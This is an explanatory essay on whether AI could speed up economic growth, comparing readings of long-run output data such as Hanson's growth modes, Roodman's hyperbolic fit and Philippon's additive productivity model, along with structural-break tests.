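# Will AI speed up economic growth as the Industrial Revolution did? How to read the long-run data

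## What the growth figures measure and how to read a trend

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services that a country, or the whole world, produces. Statisticians have good figures for the richest countries since the late nineteenth century. For the world, scholars have made much rougher estimates that go back to before farming. The two records are hard to reconcile, and people who forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) reach very different answers depending on which record they start from.

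Growth speeds up over the long record. According to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 per cent in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in about 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred.

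The short record shows no such pattern. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. A chart in *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, shows income sometimes a little above a steady 2 per cent growth line and sometimes a little below it.

If the trend in the short record continues, Americans in 2100 will be roughly four times as rich as they are now. For the sake of argument, Davidson naively extrapolates the long record and finds that within a few decades world output would be growing by more than 30 per cent a year, his definition of "explosive growth". At that rate, output would double in less than three years.

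### What each figure counts

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different things. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. It includes a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it, which would otherwise be counted twice. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures, also publishes "real" GDP, which removes inflation so that users can compare different periods. All the growth rates here are adjusted for inflation. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world.

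Small growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times, or how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives a good estimate. A quantity growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 0.03 per cent takes about 2,300 years.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts its series for gross world product in 10,000 BCE, at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. Because nobody recorded output then, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. By 2019 the total is $73.6 trillion. Output therefore doubled between fifteen and sixteen times in twelve thousand years, and the last doubling took only the 19 years from 2000.

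Roodman notes that until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so world output grew mostly because the population did. If the population doubles while output per person stays the same, world output doubles. The growth rate of world output is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. Roodman says world population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1 per cent a year, and the rate has halved since. If output per person had grown by a steady 2 per cent a year throughout, growth in world output would still have fallen from about 4 per cent to about 3.

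So the long-run data usually track total output, while the shorter records usually track output per person. Davidson finds the acceleration in world output per person too, and in the long-run figures for income per person in the United States, England and France. He uses total output partly because he wants to forecast it, but he grants that the argument for explosive growth is also strongest with that series. Someone who cares mainly about living standards has reason to discount that argument a little.

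A second mismatch is between the whole world and one rich country. Economists call the country or countries with the highest technology and income per person the frontier, and usually use the United States to represent it. Davidson points out that the trend is less striking for England and for Western Europe, so some of its steadiness may be particular to the United States. Poorer countries can catch up by adopting methods that already exist, but a frontier economy has nobody ahead of it to copy. Forecasters therefore split the growth of GWP into growth at the frontier, catch-up and population growth.

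Catch-up alone can raise the world's average growth rate. Suppose there are ten economies of equal size with fixed populations, and one industrialises and grows by 2 per cent a year while the other nine stand still. World growth is 0.2 per cent. If the nine then industrialise one after another, world growth rises tenfold to 2 per cent, even though no economy ever grows faster than the first one did. World growth would rise even if the nine never industrialised, because the growing economy would make up an increasing share of world output. After 111 years it would be as large as the other nine together, and world growth would have reached 1 per cent.

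Countries that industrialized late have often grown faster than the leading economies, which can lift the world average above the leaders' growth rate for a while. Roodman says that China and other historically poor countries have only so much catching up to do. A rising world growth rate since the Industrial Revolution is therefore evidence about both how industry spread and how fast the leading economies were inventing things.

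Two more measures come closer to technology itself. Their official American definitions are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like. Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly. They take the growth of output and subtract what the growth of inputs explains:

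$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} \approx \frac{\Delta Q}{Q} - w_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - w_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Here $A$ is TFP, $Q$ is output, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. The weights $w_K$ and $w_L$ are the shares of capital and labour in the value of output, and they add up to one. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 per cent and hours by 1 per cent, and that capital's share is a third. Capital accounts for 1.33 points of the growth and labour for 0.67, which leaves 1 point for TFP. Labour productivity grows by 2 per cent, half from TFP and half from giving each worker more capital.

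TFP captures whatever the other terms miss, including new technology, better management and economies of scale. The calculation also assumes competitive markets and that doubling both inputs exactly doubles output. The official productivity figures don't cover all of GDP. For instance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out general government because statisticians estimate its output mainly from what its workers earn, a method that shows little or no productivity growth whatever the workers do. A claim about the path of TFP is therefore not automatically a claim about income per person.

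### Three curves that start out alike

Growth is linear, or additive, when an economy gains the same amount every year. The percentage rate then falls, because the same gain is a shrinking share of the total. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so the economy doubles in a fixed time. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate rises. The most important kind here is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises with the size of the economy, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

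Three hypothetical economies start at 100 and grow by 2 per cent in the first year. The linear one adds 2 units every year, and the exponential one adds 2 per cent every year. The hyperbolic one's growth rate is proportional to the square root of its size, so the rate doubles when the economy becomes four times as large.

| | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size after 10 years | 120 | 122 | 123 |
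| Size after 50 years | 200 | 269 | 400 |
| Size after 90 years | 280 | 594 | 10,000 |
| Annual growth rate by year 90 | 0.7% | 2% | 20% |

The size of the hyperbolic economy after $t$ years is $100/(1 - t/100)^2$, and at year 100 the formula divides by zero. The first doubling takes about 29 years, the next 21, then 15, then 10. Each takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within the 100 years. No real economy can follow the curve to its end, so anyone who uses it to describe the past needs to explain where it stops applying.

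The shape of these curves depends on the vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, where each centimetre represents the same amount, linear growth is a straight line, and exponential and hyperbolic growth curve upwards. On a logarithmic axis, each centimetre represents multiplication by the same factor, so the distance from 100 to 1,000 is the same as the distance from 1,000 to 10,000. Exponential growth is a straight line on this axis, while linear growth gradually flattens and hyperbolic growth still curves upwards.

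A logarithmic axis suits long growth records because it shows a constant growth rate as a straight line. On an ordinary axis, any exponential that runs for long enough looks flat for ages and then shoots up, which is easy to mistake for a sudden take-off even though the growth rate never changed. Roodman's series curves upwards even on a logarithmic axis, which is evidence that growth accelerated. Its hockey-stick shape on an ordinary axis is not evidence of this by itself.

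Straightening a hyperbolic curve requires compressing the time axis as well. Roodman counts years backwards from 2047 and spaces them logarithmically. His data then lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to what he calls "gentle ripples". The fit is real, but the ripples look gentle partly because of the axis. The nine thousand years between 10,000 and 1,000 years before 2047 get the same width as the ninety years between 100 and 10 years before it.

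The table's first row shows that after a decade the exponential and hyperbolic economies differ by a little over 1 per cent. An ordinary recession can reduce output by more than that, so ten years of figures are not enough to tell the three curves apart.

The slower an economy grows, the longer the record needed to tell the curves apart. Fifty years is enough if growth starts at 2 per cent a year, but if it starts at 0.1 per cent, the curves take a thousand years to move equally far apart, and the figures must be accurate throughout. Even several centuries of medieval data can therefore be too short a record.

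The American record is also long by this standard, with more than four doublings. Starting from 100 at 2 per cent, 150 years of linear growth gives 400 and 150 years of exponential growth gives about 1,950, while hyperbolic growth reaches infinite output after 100 years. The actual path is close to the exponential one, which rules out the other two curves in their pure form with these starting values. Hardly anyone defends the pure forms, and the alternatives both assume that the trend changed at some point. Growth could be linear with a steeper slope after a particular date. It could also have been hyperbolic until something stopped the feedback, which Davidson thinks happened in about 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as output rose.

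### Jumps, kinks and how to test for them

A new technology could raise the level of output once without changing the growth rate. If the exponential economy above gains 10 per cent in one go, it reaches 296 after fifty years instead of 269, and it stays 10 per cent ahead. On a logarithmic axis, the line jumps once and then continues at the same slope. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an article by the economist Charles Jones, illustrates this with software spending, which is about 2 per cent of the US economy. If software cost nothing and everybody could have all they wanted, output would get a limited boost, and only once, because software cannot become free again.

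A technology could instead raise the growth rate. An economy that moves from 2 to 3 per cent a year reaches 438 after fifty years and about 1,430 after ninety, and its line on the logarithmic axis has a kink where the steeper slope begins. Economists call a lasting change of slope like this a structural break. If the growth rate keeps rising, the line gets steadily steeper and has no single break date. The hyperbolic economy is smaller than the 3 per cent economy after fifty years, at 400 against 438, but seven times as large after ninety.

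These cases are hard to tell apart while a change is under way. If that one-off 10 per cent gain arrives over a decade, measured growth runs at about 3 per cent for ten years before it drops back to 2. During those ten years, the figures look the same as they would if the growth rate had risen permanently.

Statisticians have formal tests for breaks in a trend. The classic one, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, splits the record at a chosen date, as Hansen (1992) explains. The researcher fits one trend to the years before that date and another to the years after it. Two trends always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom to follow random fluctuations in the data, so the researcher checks whether the difference between them is larger than chance would usually produce in a record with no break. By convention, the researcher accepts a false alarm in about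 one in twenty tests of such records.

That error rate holds only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen's example is the oil shock of 1974. Everyone believes that output slowed in many countries after it, but they believe this because they have seen the figures, so a standard test at 1974 cannot confirm it. If a researcher tested a hundred candidate dates in a series with no break, and the tests were independent, at least one date would look significant more than 99 per cent of the time. The tests are not independent, because neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above one in twenty. The start of the Industrial Revolution is open to the same objection as 1974, because historians picked it knowing what came after.

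The remedy is to test every possible date and judge the largest result against a higher threshold than would apply to a date fixed in advance (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2013). Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but Hansen notes that researchers made little use of it for decades because nobody had worked out how large the largest result tends to be when there is no break. Researchers developed that theory around 1990.

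Passing the threshold in a properly conducted test shows only that one unchanging trend does not fit. Either a sudden kink or a slow drift in the growth rate can produce that result. A series that accumulates random shocks can also look like a trend with breaks. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts methods for telling the two apart among the three major advances of the preceding fifteen years.

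Tests also miss real changes. In his earlier paper Hansen examined the growth of US output per person from 1889 to 1987, using a test that does not require the date of a change to be specified. Other economists had argued that one year's growth carried over into the next much more strongly during the Depression and the Second World War than before or after, and the estimates for the separate periods did differ widely: −0.12 before 1930, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947 and 0.05 afterwards. The test found no significant change in this carry-over. Hansen then ran it on artificial data in which both the carry-over and the size of the fluctuations changed. It detected the change in carry-over 11 per cent of the time, which is also how often it gave a false alarm when nothing had changed. This example concerns the persistence of growth, not its average rate, but it is a good reason not to conclude that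 no break occurred just because a test on a century of annual data finds no significant one.

### Five readings of the record

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into growth regimes, each with a roughly constant rate far above the previous one, and considers whether another is coming. The economist Thomas Philippon, whose paper is the subject of The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, argues that TFP grows by a constant amount each year and that this amount increases only at rare breaks. Roodman fits one continuous acceleration to the last twelve thousand years, in which the world economy tends to grow faster as it gets larger. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that if machines can replace human labour, growth would speed up radically under almost any standard assumptions.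 In Davidson's version of the argument, growth could become explosive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that automating intelligence may raise the growth rate but expects any rise to come slowly because of weak links, the tasks that hold back total output when other tasks cannot make up for them.

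## The case for separate growth regimes, with a faster one still to come

People often divide the human past into eras of hunting, farming and industry, and the economist Robin Hanson expressed that division as a formula. In his account, the world economy has changed regime twice since humans appeared, and each new regime grows about a hundred times faster than the last. He finished his paper on this in December 2000, but the fitted numbers below come from his May 2000 revision.

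### Two ways to fit two million years

Hanson took most of his data from Brad De Long, an economic historian who had extended estimates of world output back to 1 million BCE. De Long had no records of income for most of that time, so he inferred it from population growth. Hanson discarded the population figures from before 10,000 BCE, which he considered forty-year-old speculation. He replaced them with estimates of about ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The series has 54 data points and measures output by how many people it could support at bare subsistence.

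His first model adds up four exponentials:

$$W(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}2^{(t-t_i)/D_i}$$

Here $W$ is world output in year $t$, $D_i$ is the doubling time of mode $i$ (Hanson's word for a growth regime), and $t_i$ is the year in which that mode's output would have supported exactly one person. The largest term dominates the growth rate. A slow mode that started much earlier is larger at first, but a faster one always overtakes it eventually.

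A plain sum gives the analyst no control over how abruptly one mode replaces another. Hanson's second model therefore combines an old mode $x$ and a new mode $y$ in a form with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which economists normally use to describe how easily one input replaces another:

$$C(x,y;a)=(x^a+y^a)^{1/a}$$

When the power $a$ is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher power makes the switch sharper, and a power near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson combines hunting $H$ with farming $F$, and then the result with industry $I$:

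$$W=C\big(C(H,F;\,2.4),\,I;\,0.094\big)$$

The table gives both fits. The speed-up is the previous mode's doubling time divided by the new one's. For hunting, the previous "mode" is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson includes brain growth as a reference point but concedes that it is not obviously growth in output.

| Fit and mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth in output due to the mode | Speed-up |
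|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 420-fold | 150 |
| Sum: farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 180-fold | 270 |
| Sum: unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 9-fold | 15 |
| Sum: industry | 15 years | 1903 | over 79-fold | 4 |
| CES: hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 480-fold | 150 |
| CES: farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 190-fold | 250 |
| CES: industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590-fold | 140 |

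Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 per cent for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7 per cent for the CES version. The best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an average error of 10 per cent. He prefers the CES version, mainly because he has no good interpretation of the 58-year mode. A sum of three exponentials fits visibly worse, but the fourth seems to be there only to let growth rise gradually between farming and industry.

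### Why industry arrived more smoothly than farming

The CES formula makes the economy's growth rate a weighted average of the rates of the two modes:

$$g_W=\frac{x^a g_x+y^a g_y}{x^a+y^a}$$

The new mode's weight rises from 10 to 90 per cent while $(y/x)^a$ rises 81-fold. For farming, the power $a$ is 2.4, so $y/x$ has to rise only about sixfold. This takes roughly 2,400 years, or 1 per cent of the time hunting economies needed to double. For industry, $a$ is 0.094, so $y/x$ has to double 67 times, which takes about 430 years, nearly half of farming's doubling time. The industrial transition is therefore shorter in years, but far more gradual relative to the doubling time of the economy it replaces.

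Hanson's explanation is that hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming. He calls modes complements when the power is below 1, a looser use of the term than usual. The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-a)$, or about 1.1 for industry, so even here one mode can replace the other fairly well. For farming the same expression is negative and has no ordinary meaning, so the power is easier to read as a measure of how abrupt each transition was.

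Because the transition is gradual, industry does not overtake the old mode until 2020. Oddly, much of the non-farm economy of 2000 therefore has to count as part of the old mode. Hal Finney, who read a draft that gave the date as 2019, wrote that he had first taken it for a typing error. In a mailing-list reply in March 2000, Hanson promised to improve the presentation of the "awkward parts".

Hanson suggests that the new growth mode may reflect a change in how knowledge spreads, rather than industry itself. Networks of specialists may have taken over from the slow diffusion of seeds and tools. As evidence, he looks for activities that were already growing at the new speed before the whole economy was. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He considers the matching doubling times only weak support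 for this explanation.

### How the forecast works

To extrapolate, Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones in how much faster the new mode grows and how much output grows before it arrives. He treats both as random draws from distributions that do not change over time.

In the CES version, the industrial economy will eventually double every 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks. Dividing that by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next growth regime.

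The timing is much less certain. If industry lasted for as much growth in output as farming or hunting did, the next mode should already have arrived, in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many doublings as brain growth, the date would be 2072. Hanson also counts the doublings of each mode's own term while that mode dominates, which gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

There would be little warning. In his illustration, a mode with a 2.3-week doubling time first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value (for example, from 4 per cent to about 4.24 per cent). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

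The result depends heavily on the speed-up and also on the starting point, because 6.3 years is an estimate of the doubling time that industrial growth is approaching. Hanson put the actual doubling time in 2000 at about 15 years.

| Speed-up | New doubling time, starting from 6.3 years | New doubling time, starting from 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 250-fold | 9 days | 3 weeks |
| 150-fold | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
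| 60-fold | 5 weeks | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 18 months |
| 3-fold | 2 years | 5 years |

Hanson's later popular account mixes the two columns. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* (passage reproduced in Econlib, 2008) applies a speed-up of between 60- and 250-fold to an economy that doubles in about 15 years, and gets a new doubling time of a week to a month. The division gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month follows from the six-year doubling time, but *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hanson wrote in 2004, had explained that on that basis the last speed-up was about 150-fold, not 60-fold.

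The broader conclusion depends less on the exact number of weeks. An eightfold speed-up from the latest doubling of world output, which took 19 years, would be enough to take growth past 30 per cent a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Both transitions in Hanson's preferred fit were at least seventeen times as large. Hanson also considers a "slow" next mode that doubles output every two years. Even if it lasted twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would end after forty years, with output up a millionfold. He therefore expects growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

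His confidence varied between versions of the paper. In the May 2000 revision, he concludes that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. In the final version, which *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, he writes "could see" instead, and he says in the abstract that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

### How much two transitions can support

"Weakly" seems right, because the sample is tiny. Only two of the three speed-ups are transitions between modes of economic growth. If Hanson is right that the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as those two, and the draws are independent, it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between them, because three such draws are equally likely to come in any order. Counting brain growth raises the chance that the next speed-up falls within the range of the earlier ones to one in two. The three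 CES estimates agree closely, but this is little evidence of how far the next speed-up could stray from them. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* calls the size of the next jump the key thing to guess. *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

The analyst also chooses how many modes there are. The four-term sum fits almost as well as the CES version, and its last two speed-ups are 15-fold and 4-fold. From the four-term sum, Hanson calculates a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The result therefore ranges from about three weeks to four years, depending on whether the 58-year term is a real mode or only helps the model fit a slow transition. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to four years for a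 transition within the next 50 years or so. The narrower forecast of 2000 came from a change of formula and revised data, not from any new transition.

A close fit is weak evidence for the formula too. Each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola needs two or three. He chooses the values that minimize the squared errors, without a theory of how those errors arise. Roodman objects to this practice in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Without such a theory, any curve can count as a fit, because whatever it misses can be treated as noise.

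As a harder test, Hanson fitted both versions only to the figures up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the twentieth century, when output in his series grew 37-fold. The four-term sum forecast 35-fold growth, which is impressive, although Hanson had seen the whole record when he chose the form of the model. The CES version forecast 22-fold growth because it put industry's takeover in about 2060, but it recovered almost the same eventual doubling time, 6.4 years. Hanson concludes that the model predicts growth rates better than dates.

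The years from 2000 to 2019 provide another test. Hanson's fitted values imply that output should have grown over that period by a factor of about 2.4 in the four-term sum and 2.7 in the CES version. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives an actual factor of 2. Part of the gap arises because De Long's preferred series, which Hanson used, includes an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Continuing that allowance at the same annual rate would raise the observed factor to about 2.3, close to the four-term sum but well short of the CES version, in which growth should still have been climbing towards 11 or 12 per cent a year. Nineteen years that include a global financial crisis cannot settle the matter, but they count against the CES version, which Hanson prefers.

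Roodman also doubts the prehistoric population figures that Hanson substituted. The half-million estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error, since the area and population density behind it multiply to 9.65 million. The estimate of ten thousand comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of living people, so it doesn't count everyone alive at the time.

Growth still speeds up with farming if we go back to the older figures. They start with 125,000 people in 1 million BCE and reach 4 million in 10,000 BCE. That is five doublings, or about one every 200,000 years, which is close to Hanson's rate. But the population grew only 32-fold over that period, and growth within a mode is supposed to be typically a few hundredfold. So the correction mostly makes the forecast of when the next mode will arrive less reliable.

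Hanson has also proposed testing the idea on the distant past. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* restates his forecast that within about a century the economy will shift, over no more than five years, to doubling every month or faster. If the hypothesis is right, he writes, human capacities should have grown fairly smoothly throughout the foraging era, apart from temporary disasters. Evidence of several distinct accelerations in that era would count against it, though he admits that the data are poor.

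None of this rules out separate regimes. In an addendum to his essay, Garfinkel, who is sceptical of forecasts of explosive growth, finds it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition. Roodman's results also offer some support. When he predicts growth at each date by fitting his model of continuous acceleration only to earlier data, actual growth is faster than predicted in the first century of the Industrial Revolution and slower than predicted since 1960. A jump to a new, steady growth rate would produce such errors.

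### What could start a new regime

The equations include every growth mode from the beginning, so, as Roodman points out, the growth behind the Industrial Revolution was in some sense already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Taken literally, this is absurd. World output in 2019 could have supported about 184 billion people at subsistence. If nearly all of that output came from a mode that doubles every 15 years, that mode would have supported less than one person before the fifteenth century. Something that the formula leaves out must have created industry at a particular time.

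Hanson answers that a mode may need a minimum scale. Perhaps industry could not work until the world economy had reached a certain size, density or level of technology. Or perhaps a larger economy makes more attempts at finding a new mode, so the discovery tends to come at a roughly predictable size. Either idea would explain why faster growth did not start earlier, but Hanson has no independent estimate of the scale that the next mode requires. He can only assume that it resembles the earlier ones, and on one of his measures the economy passed that point in the last century.

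In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson argued that a revolutionary speed-up needs a remarkable enabling technology, and that machine intelligence at or above the human level would qualify. He had already pointed to machine intelligence in his 2000 paper. Computer hardware had been doubling in performance every one to two years for decades, and several forecasters expected computers to be able to replace most human labour by about the mid-2020s. Formal models, including one of his own, suggested that the economy might then double in a year or less.

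Computers fit his account of how modes begin, in which a small activity grows much faster than the rest of the economy and eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows. But he warns that nearly all such activities slow down as the size of the economy limits them, and very few transform it. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also argues that a technology must greatly raise the return on investment to bring fast growth sooner. Without such a technology, he thought then, historical trends pointed to a switch in about a century and a half.

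The comparison with hardware also suggests a slower next mode than the forecast of a doubling every two weeks, which is based only on extrapolating past speed-ups. The number of scientific journals was doubling every 15 years long before the world economy was. If computer hardware is a similar early sign of the next transition, its growth suggests an economy that doubles every year or two. That would still be explosive growth by Davidson's definition.

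## The case for linear growth with rare breaks

Within each of Hanson's regimes, the economy grows by a roughly constant percentage. Thomas Philippon of New York University also divides history at rare breaks, but in *Additive Growth* (2022) he argues that TFP rises by the same amount every year between those breaks. He writes that new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it".

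Leaving out random shocks, the two rival equations are:

$$\text{Exponential: } A_{t+1}=A_t+gA_t \qquad\qquad \text{Additive: } A_{t+1}=A_t+b$$

Here $A$ is TFP. When TFP doubles, its yearly gain also doubles in the exponential equation but stays at $b$ in the additive one.

Philippon sets US TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That is 2.45 per cent of the 1947 level, not of the current level. Rounding the gain to 0.025 shows what it does to the percentage rate:

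| | 1947 | 1967 | 1987 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, rising by 0.025 a year | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Growth rate of that series | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.25% | 1% |
| TFP, rising by 2.5% a year | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

An economist who expected productivity to grow 2.5 per cent a year would have been badly disappointed by 2007. Economists have puzzled over the American productivity slowdown for decades, but Philippon argues that there was no slowdown, because productivity kept rising by the same amount each year.

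### Which equation forecasts better

The linear and exponential equations fit TFP from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, so Philippon extends each fit to 2019. The straight line stays close to actual TFP, while the exponential curve ends up well above it.

The result from a single split could be luck, so he also makes a new forecast from each year, using only the data up to then. For the United States from 1890 to 2019, the typical error ten years ahead is 8.6 per cent of average TFP with the additive equation and 10.7 per cent with the exponential one. Twenty years ahead, the errors are 14.5 and 20.9 per cent. The additive forecasts are better in all 23 countries in the dataset, which is by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat.

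Philippon (2023), in a revised version of *Additive Growth*, tested how often chance alone would produce such a result by simulating 5,000 economies that grew exponentially, with the average growth and volatility of the post-war United States. The additive equation did slightly better in a quarter of them, but its advantage was as large as in the real data in only 2 per cent. Among the simulated economies in which growth happened to slow, the figure was 4 per cent. This is decent evidence against an exponential trend with a fixed rate. It doesn't count against one whose rate fell for a separate reason, since every simulated economy had a constant underlying rate.

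That gap matters because the additive equation forecasts better mostly by getting the current growth rate right. When the series in the table reaches 2.5, the additive forecast for ten years later is 2.75. Extrapolating the average percentage rate of the previous forty years, about 1.3 per cent, gives 2.84. Using the latest rate of 1 per cent gives 2.76, almost the same as the additive forecast. Ten-year forecasts therefore show that percentage growth has been falling, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it fell because growth is additive.

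### Starting from 90 per cent confidence in the exponential

In the latest version of the argument, *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) let both $b$ and $g$ drift over time. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They use US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946, and start with a 90 per cent probability that the exponential equation is the better one. They update this probability according to how well each equation would have predicted TFP ten years ahead, and damp the updating so that a short run of good forecasts can't decide the result.

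The additive equation's probability stays near 10 per cent until about the 1970s, then climbs close to 100 per cent, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The early data were too weak to settle the question. When the economist Robert Solow first measured American TFP, he had figures for 1909 to 1949, and data from those years alone barely change the probabilities.

A probability near 100 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison includes only two models. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that neither is likely to be exactly true, and that they could not reject a model whose path curves upwards more gently than an exponential.

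An equation can also score well by predicting the size of random fluctuations rather than the trend. Philippon had already found that fluctuations in US TFP were about as large after the Second World War as before it in absolute terms, but much smaller in percentage terms, which favours the additive equation. So Jones and colleagues also compare the central forecasts alone. On an index that starts at 1 in 1890 and ends above 8, the typical ten-year error is 0.26 for the additive equation and 0.40 for the exponential.

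Comparing an additive equation with breaks to an exponential one without them is unfair, because breaks give an equation more freedom to fit the data. In one check, Jones and colleagues allow the exponential equation two breaks and the additive equation only one, and the additive equation still fits better.

Jones and colleagues then examine professional productivity forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected ten-year forecasts of US output per hour since 1992, and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers has published its own in most years since 1983. Jones and colleagues convert both sets into forecasts of TFP and calculate which equation makes them more probable. Again starting with a 90 per cent probability for the exponential equation, they become almost certain that the surveyed forecasters use something like the additive one. They reach the same conclusion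 about the Council's forecasts before those of 2017 to 2021, which were unusually optimistic. Where the survey's forecasts differed from the additive equation's, the equation's were more accurate, especially between 2010 and 2020.

Jones and colleagues claim only that competent forecasters end up with numbers close to a straight-line forecast, not that they consciously think in straight lines. But a forecaster who believes in exponential growth and keeps lowering the rate to match recent years would publish nearly the same figures, as the 2.75 and 2.76 above illustrate.

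The international results are more mixed than in 2022. The additive equation forecasts better in 22 of the 23 countries after 1950. Jones and colleagues name Ireland, where multinational companies distort GDP, as the exception. But their table of forecast errors shows the one bad result for Greece, so two rows may have been swapped. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan also rises in roughly straight lines, but both were catching up, and catch-up growth normally slows in percentage terms as the gap closes. The results for China, which has a break around 1980, are inconclusive. In the abstract of a later version from the same year, Jones and colleagues call growth "conditionally additive" and make the strong claim only for the United States, describing the international figures as consistent with it.

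The gain per year isn't always constant either. As a fraction of the American level in 1947, the euro area's annual gain fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. Philippon sees it as a merit of his benchmark that these appear as real slowdowns, while the United States, Denmark and Sweden continued without a similar slowdown. The annual gain can therefore more than halve without any technology disappearing.

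### Three bends in four centuries

No single straight line fits the longer record. Philippon finds one break in the US data and dates it to 1933, though he says it could lie anywhere between the late 1920s and the start of the Second World War. On an index set at 1 in 1890, TFP rises by 0.017 a year before the break and by 0.057 a year after it.

For earlier centuries he uses Britain as the frontier economy. The TFP dataset he uses starts in 1890, so he infers a British series from income per person by assuming that hours worked per person and capital's share of income never changed, assumptions he calls "heroic". The 2023 version joins the British series to the American one at 1930, when the index is 1. The growth rates in this table are calculated from the combined series' approximate levels of 0.3 in 1650, 0.5 in 1830 and a little under 5 in 2020.

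| Segment | Gain per year | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Percentage growth jumps at each break and then declines. The ninefold jump in slope at 1930 is exaggerated because the series switches countries at that point. Within the American data, the slope slightly more than triples.

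Philippon links the breaks to general-purpose technologies, which are inventions, such as electricity, that change the way much of the economy works. The link is most convincing for the 1930s, when American firms were adopting electric power and the internal combustion engine on a large scale, decades after their invention. He cites the second industrial revolution for the 1830 break, but he also uses that name for the inventions behind the 1930s break. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, associates 1830 with the railways.

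No obvious technology explains the break around 1650. Philippon suggests that people may have worked more, as cottage industry spread through the countryside and a larger share of the population took paid work. He also notes that England had no food crises between 1650 and 1725, and that newer estimates of English productivity show a similarly early start. But if longer hours explain the rise, it was not a rise in TFP.

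### What the breaks leave unexplained

Philippon combines the segments and the breaks in one formula for the expected gain:

$$E[A_{t+1}-A_t]=(1-p)\,b_t+p\,\bar{\xi}A_t$$

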